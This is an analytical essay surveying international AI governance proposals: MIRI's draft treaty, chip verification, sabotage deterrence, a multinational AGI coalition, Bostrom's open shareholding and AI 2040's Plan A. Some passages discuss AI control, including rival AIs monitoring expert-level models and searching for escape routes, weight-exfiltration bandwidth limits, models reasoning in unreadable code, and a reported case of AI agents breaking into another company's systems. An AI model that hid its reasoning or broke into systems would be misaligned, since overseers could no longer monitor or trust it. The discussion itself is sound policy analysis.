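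Article VII would let inspectors monitor how the chips are used, through cameras, power readings, records of each job and devices on the chips themselves. If inspectors still couldn't tell whether a site was following the rules, its owner would have to switch it off.

### Limits on research

Better training methods would weaken the limits on training, as they weaken the thresholds in the disclosure laws. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 10^22 in just over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week, without telling anyone. If the compute needed fell tenfold each year, the same drop would take two years.

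Article VIII therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many small sites. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to stop capabilities from rising.

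Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations, including former AI laboratories. Monitoring the people who build frontier models today might be feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and the head of one laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. But tens of millions of people may have basic AI skills, and a few of them could develop a better training method on ordinary computers without giving inspectors a reason to visit.

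AI that does research makes a treaty harder to enforce, a problem that the draft mostly avoids. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up progress towards superintelligence and were therefore safe to leave running. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic suggests that this judgement is out of date. An agreement signed now would have to stop people from using existing models for banned research, so inspectors would need to know what users were asking the models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this monitoring would be much more invasive, and gave that as a reason to sign early.

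### Inspections and punishments

Article X encourages countries to use their own satellites and spies, and to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It also allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

This procedure has a serious flaw. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, which are the ones that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because asking amounts to an accusation, which is a hostile act. A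 similar rule for AI would need a larger council, since two members can't outvote each other.

If a country suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

Article XII would let a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. These "Protective Actions" could also target countries that never signed the treaty. The country should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless there is no time. It would have to publish its reasons, spare civilians where practical and stop once the threat was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

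Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows limits on its use. But the country that attacks also decides whether its evidence is good enough. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and since it works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

The other articles let the technical body test new models and let the Council amend the agreement without a vote of the members. A country could leave with 12 months' notice under Article XV, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do this after deciding that the agreement threatened its vital interests. For countries that fear such a withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest switches that would let the two superpowers permanently disable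 each other's chips.

### Steps towards an agreement

Because no government is ready to sign, Scher and colleagues describe six possible stages, of which the first three lead up to the agreement:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Both countries start to track chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres and powerful AI systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
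3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect.

In the fifth stage, the world uses the extra time to work on alignment, unemployment and the concentration of power. In the last stage, it builds superintelligence safely. The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened, because they would make each country less likely to misread the other's AI projects as preparation for an attack.

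### What inspectors can check today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published research, so secret work may be further ahead. The table lists the methods that matter most for a treaty.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Usable now | Need many staff and can't watch constantly |
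| Power monitoring | Usable now for large sites | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Software that recognizes training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Chip register | Near-term | Relies on finding chips that owners don't declare |
| Checks on a chip's location | Near-term | Could be open to large-scale spoofing |
| Counters on chips that limit total operations | Needs research | No working prototype |
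| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | No secure, efficient version for frontier models |
| Chips that need several governments' approval to train | Speculative | No prototype, and no plan for who holds the keys |

To check a chip's location, trusted computers in known places send it a coded question and time its answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

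Proof of training would work more like an audit. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the calculations on a trusted computer and checks that the results match the saved copies. If the developer had faked 1% of the record to hide a banned job, checking 300 random intervals would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The audit covers only chips that the developer has declared.

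A cruder way to prevent training is for inspectors to replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones. The data centre could keep serving customers, because with 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections to train a large model together than to answer users' questions. But start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and one of these projects exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. These models are far behind the frontier, but slow cables would remain a good safeguard only if the research ban stopped this work quickly.

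Ansari's main finding is that the methods most useful for a treaty are mostly the least developed. Designing secure chips would take 18 months to four years, and replacing enough old ones would take another four. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. A few companies control advanced chipmaking, which makes it possible to impose such designs, but Ansari thinks their control could weaken by about 2032, or 2036 on a more optimistic view. A programme that started in 2027 might therefore finish too late.

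The MIRI plan doesn't have to wait for secure chips, because it begins with on-site inspectors and requires shutting down whatever they can't check. Scher and colleagues also think engineers could add security devices to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. An early treaty is therefore possible, but it would be more expensive and intrusive than one made once the technology is mature. Shutting down data centres that customers and hospitals rely on would be very disruptive, and governments would face strong pressure to accept weaker checks.

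No chip can be completely secure against a state that owns it and has a laboratory to take it apart, but Ansari argues that complete security isn't necessary. Opening thousands of chips one by one would be impractical, so it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. A backdoor that a government planted at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip made there.

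### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for buildings and equipment. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can produce, just as frontier AI requires advanced chips, which few factories can make. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. Inspectors could monitor large data centres in much the same way.

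The comparison is much weaker for software, because copying a model, unlike stealing uranium, leaves nothing missing for an inspector to notice. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the published models and try only to prevent major upgrades.

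Compute requirements have also fallen to a third each year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that amount had fallen at the same rate, it would have dropped to about 100 grams after five years, and nuclear inspections would have become nearly hopeless. This is why the MIRI agreement depends so heavily on its research ban. The nuclear record is much less encouraging for such a ban, since physicists' attempts at secrecy had limited success and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

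A ban on superintelligence would also have to work better than the nuclear treaties have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, even one such failure could be fatal.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that failures can be as instructive as successes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. According to one study in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries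 from getting the bomb.

The MIRI draft avoids the main fault of the Baruch Plan by giving the United States and China equal power. But it would still require the United States to give up its lead, and other countries to accept rules that two governments could change without them. Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it was also unequal. Some of those countries could rely on a superpower's protection, and all were promised peaceful nuclear technology, so an AI treaty would probably need to offer something comparable.

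Hatz also describes research on how briefly such opportunities last. Between 1944 and 1951, leaders shocked by the bomb seriously discussed plans that would normally have seemed naive. A similar shock from AI might give negotiators only a few years, which is a good reason to have a draft ready.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if those failed. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every country from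 trying.

The approach has advantages over a treaty because it requires no inspectors, trust or new institutions, and states already have the spies and hackers it needs. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine it with controls to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and with investment in American competitiveness.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100 and the damage from sabotage at −20. It would gain on average from trying unless its rivals could stop it more than 83% of the time. To do that, the rivals would have to notice the project, recognize how close it was to success and destroy enough of it. A sudden improvement in training methods might be invisible from outside, and a backup copy of the model could survive an attack.

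Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. Leaders might take that risk if they could see an intelligence explosion happening, just as President Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But a threat that becomes believable only then could fail to prevent the project and then start a war.

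Nuclear deterrence is simpler than deterrence by sabotage because it relies on retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent, when the evidence is uncertain. Clear agreed limits would help, since a country that crossed one would know what to expect. Article XII of the MIRI draft authorizes sabotage against anyone who breaks published rules, which seems safer than leaving each government to guess the other's limits.

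### Racing to stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete hard to build superintelligence first. A large lead would let the country slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on alignment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely. His argument appeals to people who think that China would cheat on a treaty or that no treaty will come in time.

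Rendall and colleagues accept that the fear of permanent dictatorship is reasonable, but reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The plan assumes that China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also relies on American leaders choosing to use their lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

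They also question whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Its public statements and behaviour don't clearly show an attempt to get there first, but this evidence is only suggestive, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that benefit from it. The United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. If American leaders keep describing a race, China may decide that it has to join one.

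The reply is more convincing as an argument against racing than as an argument for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a worldwide moratorium could last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They prefer cooperation on safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. Rival countries have a similar interest in each other keeping control of their AI. Sharing alignment methods would require little inspection, but it would help only if such methods existed and developers took the time to use them.

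### What governments have said and written down

Public support for a ban has grown faster than government support. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. MIRI's draft treaty tries to supply the thresholds and means of enforcement that the statement lacks.

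World leaders discussed control of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which Altman helped write, went further and would have given an international agency inspection powers.

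None of these leaders endorsed a ban as broad as MIRI's. Aguirre wanted every country to halt recursive self-improvement, license AI systems before development and again before release, and make executives criminally liable for serious harm. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

Despite Trump's speech, the United States and China have begun to talk. After a summit in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel resembles the secure lines in the second stage of the MIRI plan. It could help if AI agents from one country broke into systems in the other, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the first country's government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack.

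Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

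In 2024, both governments put in writing their agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the spoken promise goes further, but it is easier to deny or reinterpret, and neither country could check whether the other's army was keeping it. The incident channel is more practical, though it doesn't limit chips, training or research.

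## Who should build it, a multinational project or open shareholding

Inspections and halt agreements limit what people may build, but they leave open who should build superintelligence if the world decides to go ahead. At present, it would probably be an American or Chinese company. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes a joint project of democratic governments and includes a draft treaty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to companies but let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Both proposals are tentative. Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong, and Bostrom mainly wants a corporate option to be considered.

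### A coalition with an American majority

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Members held shares and voted roughly in proportion to them. The United States began with about 61% and lost its majority as other countries joined.

The AGI project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Ownership would be split as follows:

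- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population
- 23% for other governments, companies and individuals, sold in stages to pay for successive training runs

Only governments would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the aims it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

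The project would hire one or more AI companies and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Members would need its permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 operations. Forethought hopes the project would gain a long enough lead to pause for months during an intelligence explosion, and would accept reaching AGI sooner to get that lead. But according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a tenth of the threshold compute, so a rival could obey the limit and still compete. The project could lower the threshold, but would need to do so from the start.

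Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To stop the United States from seizing the finished AI, all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them took six of the nine founders. Shamir's secret sharing could do this by splitting a key so that any six pieces reveal it but fewer reveal nothing. This protects stored weights better than a running model, which normally has to be decrypted. Forethought doubts that Washington would accept foreign kill switches. A footnote in its *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

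Non-members would be in good standing if they had neither attacked members nor trained models above the threshold without permission. They would get cheap but limited access to the project's models, a share of the profits, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would get none of this and could not take part in AI-related trade.

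Forethought compares the project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Limits one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a longer lead | More bureaucracy; secrets harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; probably better security | Centralized power is easier to abuse; less innovation |
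| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or conflict |

Forethought tentatively prefers the coalition, though the author has become more hesitant since first proposing it. The author now expects a milder intelligence explosion and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes would strengthen the case for regulated companies.

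### A company with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom's proposal is much closer to what already exists. Anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, or in Meta, although a few people control both. In the fullest version, a single listed American company, "AGI Corp", would lead development. Governments could subsidize it and restrict its competitors' access to chips. Another version keeps several competing companies, and Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions.

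Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. Sovereign wealth funds and charities could invest on behalf of people too poor to buy shares themselves. Different classes of share could separate profits from control. In Bostrom's illustration, an A share has one vote, a B share 10 and a C share 1,000, but all receive profits. Only citizens of countries that accept common AI safety rules might be allowed to buy B and C shares.

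Suppose the company issues 900,000 A shares, 99,000 B shares and 1,000 C shares. The C shareholders, perhaps the founders, would own 0.1% of the company but have 35% of the votes. If Chinese investors bought 20% of the company, all in A shares, they would have about 7% of the votes. Wide ownership would therefore spread profits much more reliably than it would spread influence over the company.

The American government could still vet the company's staff, ban unsafe products and stop development until the company met safety standards. The government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could keep some data centres and model weights abroad to make those promises harder to break. Bostrom also expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to defend their investment.

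Stronger corporate governance would include more frequent board meetings and better internal oversight. Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, objects that the current system lacks both this governance and the government safety framework. The White House accord has since added a promise of independent board committees, but nobody enforces it. Unless both stronger governance and the safety framework are in place, wide shareholding would change who profits from AI but do little to make it safer.

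### What a good institution should do

Years earlier, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, set out criteria meant to appeal to people with very different politics. They asked how the special features of superintelligence should change what anyone wants from government, whatever they wanted before. Their answers fall under four headings:

- Efficiency: society gains the benefits of AI soon, while avoiding catastrophe and chaos.
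- Allocation: everyone exposed to the risk shares in the benefits, and wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated.
- Population: people don't mistreat digital minds that can suffer, or create them in unmanageable numbers.
- Process: decision-makers understand the technology, act quickly and can change the rules.

Bostrom helped write these criteria and also designed one of the two institutions, so a second set is useful. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) offers six tests for proposals to give a superintelligent AI some governing authority. Who should build the AI is a different question, but Rost first applies the tests to human institutions such as central banks, and some of the tests fit here. One is whether an institution could interfere with people arbitrarily, even if it never does. Another is whether everything would fail if that institution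 failed.

### Releasing a model that some members think unsafe

Suppose a new model could greatly speed up drug research, but British testers believe it would also help terrorists make biological weapons. The United States, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea want to release it. Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands object.

If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, the supporters include five of the nine founders and hold 59.5% of the project's equity. They need six founders and two-thirds of the votes, so the four objectors can block the release even if every other member supports it. The United States could also block a release alone, because the other members can't reach two-thirds without it.

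The draft treaty is much weaker because it leaves out the requirement for a two-thirds vote of the founders. It also leaves unclear whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If companies bought all the equity on sale and only the other 77% counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could release the model by itself. Any government negotiating to join should insist on the founders' vote.

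The objectors also have less control over what happens before release. Training a more capable model is not on the treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could approve it alone. The main restriction would be a safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes.

In the company Bostrom proposes, the managers and board would decide whether to release the model, and the American government could block a release. Bostrom calls this a dual veto because either the company or the government can stop a dangerous model, whereas in a US-only project the government alone decides. Britain could ban the model at home, vote its shares against the directors and lobby Washington, but it could not stop the release elsewhere.

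Bostrom suggests an optional kill switch that would give foreign governments more power. The data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending coded messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by staying silent, so four objecting countries would still need two more to join them. Bostrom intends the switch to protect investors from seizure, and governments would have to agree separately to use it over safety concerns.

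If the testers were right and an attack did $1 trillion of damage, much of the loss would fall on people who had no vote. The coalition's members could lose their investments, and the United States would lose the most, but the draft treaty has no plan for compensating victims. Victims might not be able to sue, because intergovernmental organizations often have legal immunity. American courts rejected a case against the UN over a cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers brought to Haiti. Victims could sue Bostrom's company, but a large enough disaster would exhaust its assets, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

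### Who would share the gains

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would be exposed to the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. Forethought's project does better here because it reserves 10% of its equity for countries in good standing. If the project made $10 trillion a year, that 10% share would come to about $125 a year for each person on Earth. However, the money would go to governments, which might not pass it on.

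Bostrom defends open shareholding using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A US-only project would score 0.96 even if all Americans benefited equally, because it would exclude about 96% of humanity. But if the citizens of each country shared equally in Forethought's multinational project, it would score roughly 0.6 to 0.85, depending on who bought the remaining equity. Bostrom's argument works against a US-only project but not against Forethought's.

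If AI makes the world extremely rich, the size of the shares might matter less than making sure everyone gets something. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. Bostrom thinks taxes, foreign aid or a few generous owners could provide this without any special shareholding. That may be right, but a guaranteed share is safer than relying on generosity.

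One reader objected that open shareholding would give a huge windfall to founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules. He said governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for instance with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion.

Neither design does much to protect the interests of digital minds. Bostrom notes that a listed company would struggle to tell shareholders it had given up billions of dollars in profit because its models might be conscious. Private investors chosen for their values might accept that loss more easily, so opening shareholding to everyone could work against one of his earlier criteria.

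### Bureaucracy and the pressure for speed

Bostrom doubts that an international organization could move fast enough or keep secrets, and notes that none runs a frontier AI project today. Forethought shares the worry about bureaucracy, which is partly why it proposes starting with a small group, hiring companies to do the work and letting the United States make routine decisions. An international project can move quickly, as Intelsat did when it put its first satellite into orbit eight months after its founding. Decisions about the releases most likely to divide the coalition would still be slow, but that is an advantage when a model could be catastrophic.

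Companies, by contrast, have a financial incentive not to delay. If investors in a company worth $1 trillion expect a 10% annual return, a six-month delay costs them about $50 billion. Bostrom replies that shareholders would also have to live with what the company built, and that the government could stop a reckless company. But if there were several companies, one that held back would lose business to the others. A single company could wait without losing business to competitors, but it would have the concentrated power that open shareholding is supposed to reduce.

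Some shareholders may want AGI sooner in the hope of living longer. Bostrom told a reader that aligned AGI could extend lives so greatly that most people would have a much longer life expectancy with AGI than without it, even if the chance of alignment were quite small. The reader replied that nobody should gamble with everyone else's lives, even with a 99% chance of success. An elderly investor might reasonably accept a risk that would be terrible for the young, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to shareholders.

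### Protection from the host government

Forethought relies on a treaty to restrain the United States, while Bostrom relies mainly on property law. He argues that property is safer because the American constitution requires the government to compensate owners, including foreigners, when it takes their property, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946.

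Property law doesn't fully protect foreign shareholders either. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Chinese investors could not be confident of keeping their shares in a crisis. The government can also seriously harm foreign shareholders without taking their shares. When it barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models in June, a foreign shareholder would have kept the shares but lost the use of the models. Any government strong enough to block a dangerous model will have this power, and no investor protection can remove it completely.

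Both designs could create a monopoly that the United States largely controls. The coalition does better on Rost's test of arbitrary power if the founders' vote and kill switches survive negotiation. Several companies would be more resilient than either monopoly, since one could fail without stopping the rest, but they would also be more likely to race. Rost warns that human checks tend to fail together once overseers can no longer understand the AI, because each check depends on their judgement. Neither design claims to solve this problem. Bostrom's is for the period before full superintelligence, and Forethought's treaty would end no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

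### Whether China would join

Forethought would invite China to invest but not to become a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as one. China would have to give up independent frontier training in exchange for a stake in a project with an American majority. It would probably keep its own programme instead, much as the Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat. Excluding China from AI-related trade as a penalty could then intensify the race that the project is meant to prevent.

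China would have to give up less under Bostrom's proposal, since it could buy shares and keep its own AI companies. He concedes that this would not be enough to make a rival stop, but thinks a financial stake might make the race somewhat less urgent. He also accepts that China might be more willing to close its programme for a joint government project than for an American company, though he thinks it is unlikely to do so for either at present.

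The two approaches can be combined. Bostrom suggests starting with a company under ordinary law and adding a treaty when governments are ready. A company could open its shares to foreigners now, but the treaty would need to give other governments a real vote on dangerous releases, because owning shares alone would not give them one.

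## AI 2040's Plan A, a proposal tested as a scenario

In *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, six researchers propose that dozens of competing companies in many countries build superintelligence, with governments making them go slowly and publish their research. They present this proposal, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in their announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

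AI 2040 recommends that the United States adopt Plan A and predicts what would follow. The scenario therefore assumes that the American government makes good decisions, but it has China and other countries follow their own interests, which includes trying to cheat. Critics can't refute the plan by arguing that an American president is unlikely to propose it, but they can fairly ask whether China would accept it and whether the two countries could enforce it.

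### From an election to an agreement

Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the scenario's main events. In 2027, Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029, the president declares that the race must end and proposes that China and the United States regulate AI together.

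In the scenario, China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that Chinese leaders share the American worries about social disruption and loss of control. They are also losing the race, so a tie would be an improvement for them.

The first version of the deal is crude because it has to work within months. Large data centre owners and their suppliers publish their purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops for about six months, though people can keep using existing models. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI compute, and most other countries have joined what is now called the Consortium.

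In the scenario, one per cent is about 2.8 million H100s. Connected together, they could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American disclosure laws, in about ten hours. The MIRI draft treaty aims to register clusters of 16 chips. Plan A can tolerate far more hidden compute because it aims only to make secret training too slow to overtake the companies working in public.

The deal might come too late. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the president in the story takes office. The AI Futures Project chose the scenario's dates to make the story concrete and would like governments to act sooner.

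### Raising the limit in steps

In 2030, the Consortium lets training resume under four principles:

- Countries slow AI development whenever they need more time to be confident that it is safe.
- Companies make almost all their AI research public.
- Companies in other countries can catch up with the leaders.
- Governments can undo the growth in compute if the deal fails.

Each country enforces these principles by regulating its own companies, and the other countries check that it does. There is no global regulator. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. They also steer companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it leaks.

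In 2035, the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses there. It doesn't assume that these AIs are aligned, so companies keep them in guarded data centres, AIs from rival companies monitor them, and teams of people and AIs constantly look for ways they could escape. Vast numbers of the expert-level AIs then work on alignment, starting with how to make themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest of the research. Larsen told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

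By 2040, regulators are confident enough to loosen the limits, and governments hand so many institutions over to AI that people could no longer shut it down. In one form of this that Alexander describes, elected or party leaders would still make policy, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The handover can't be reversed, so its outcome depends on whether the alignment research has succeeded. If it hasn't, the pause can continue instead.

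Even during the slowdown, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and a dividend paid to every adult rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million in 2035. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of AEI doubts such growth could happen outside "science fantasy", since 50% over five years would already be extraordinary for a rich country. The team is also unsure of the exact figures. But the case for slowing down doesn't depend on them, and the plan's main threat, the destruction of data centres, would be easier to carry out if the economy relied less on AI.

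### What outsiders could see and run

Plan A's second principle, total research transparency, goes much further than any disclosure law. It divides data centres into two types. Research centres train models and run experiments, and almost everything they do is open to the public. Other centres only run finished models for customers, whose conversations can stay private.

Under Plan A, outsiders could read a company's code, algorithms and experimental results, and the written reasoning of AIs that do research. They could also rent chips in a research centre and run their own experiments on a half-trained model, as the company's staff can. Model weights, customer data, some training data and a few technical settings would stay secret. Even the company's researchers could not look at the weights directly.

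The plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second and requires a copy of everything that leaves to be published, to stop anyone from smuggling the weights out. Alexander writes that stealing a model this way would take decades. That is true if the weights are about a petabyte, which would take 32 years. A one-terabyte model would take less than 12 days, so the limit would have to be much lower for smaller models, or inspectors would have to be very good at spotting weights disguised as ordinary data.

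Cotra thinks total transparency would make rules much easier to write, because scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered, as METR had to for its Frontier Risk Report. It would also make rules easier to enforce. Regulators usually have to define every exception because companies exploit vague wording. If everyone could see the work, a broad principle might be enough, since researchers at rival companies would recognize a violation and have a strong incentive to report it.

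Kokotajlo makes a similar argument about auditors. A company that knows an auditor visits once a month can misbehave between visits, and a small team of auditors might mistake dangerous training for harmless alignment research. If the records were public, a rival's experts could argue the other side, as opposing lawyers do in court.

Openness would also weaken the incentive to take risks. Suppose a company could make its models more efficient by letting them think in a code that people can't read. Today it might do so to get ahead. Under Plan A, its competitors could copy the method at once, so the company would make its models harder to monitor and gain almost no advantage. But openness could also discourage some safety research, because a company might avoid tests that would embarrass it in public.

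Cotra lists two large drawbacks. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and considers it worse.

The team's rough estimates suggest that the second drawback is smaller than it looks. The team expects about 67% of algorithmic progress to leak under total transparency. If researchers worked inside a secure site and only auditors' reports came out, about 47% would still leak, mostly in the researchers' heads. Keeping leaks to 14% would mean stopping researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. Total transparency therefore leaks about 20 percentage points more than a system that people might accept, which seems reasonable in exchange for letting thousands of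 experts check for mistakes. The loss of trade secrets is a harder problem, because the companies that would lose most also have the most money to lobby against the plan.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

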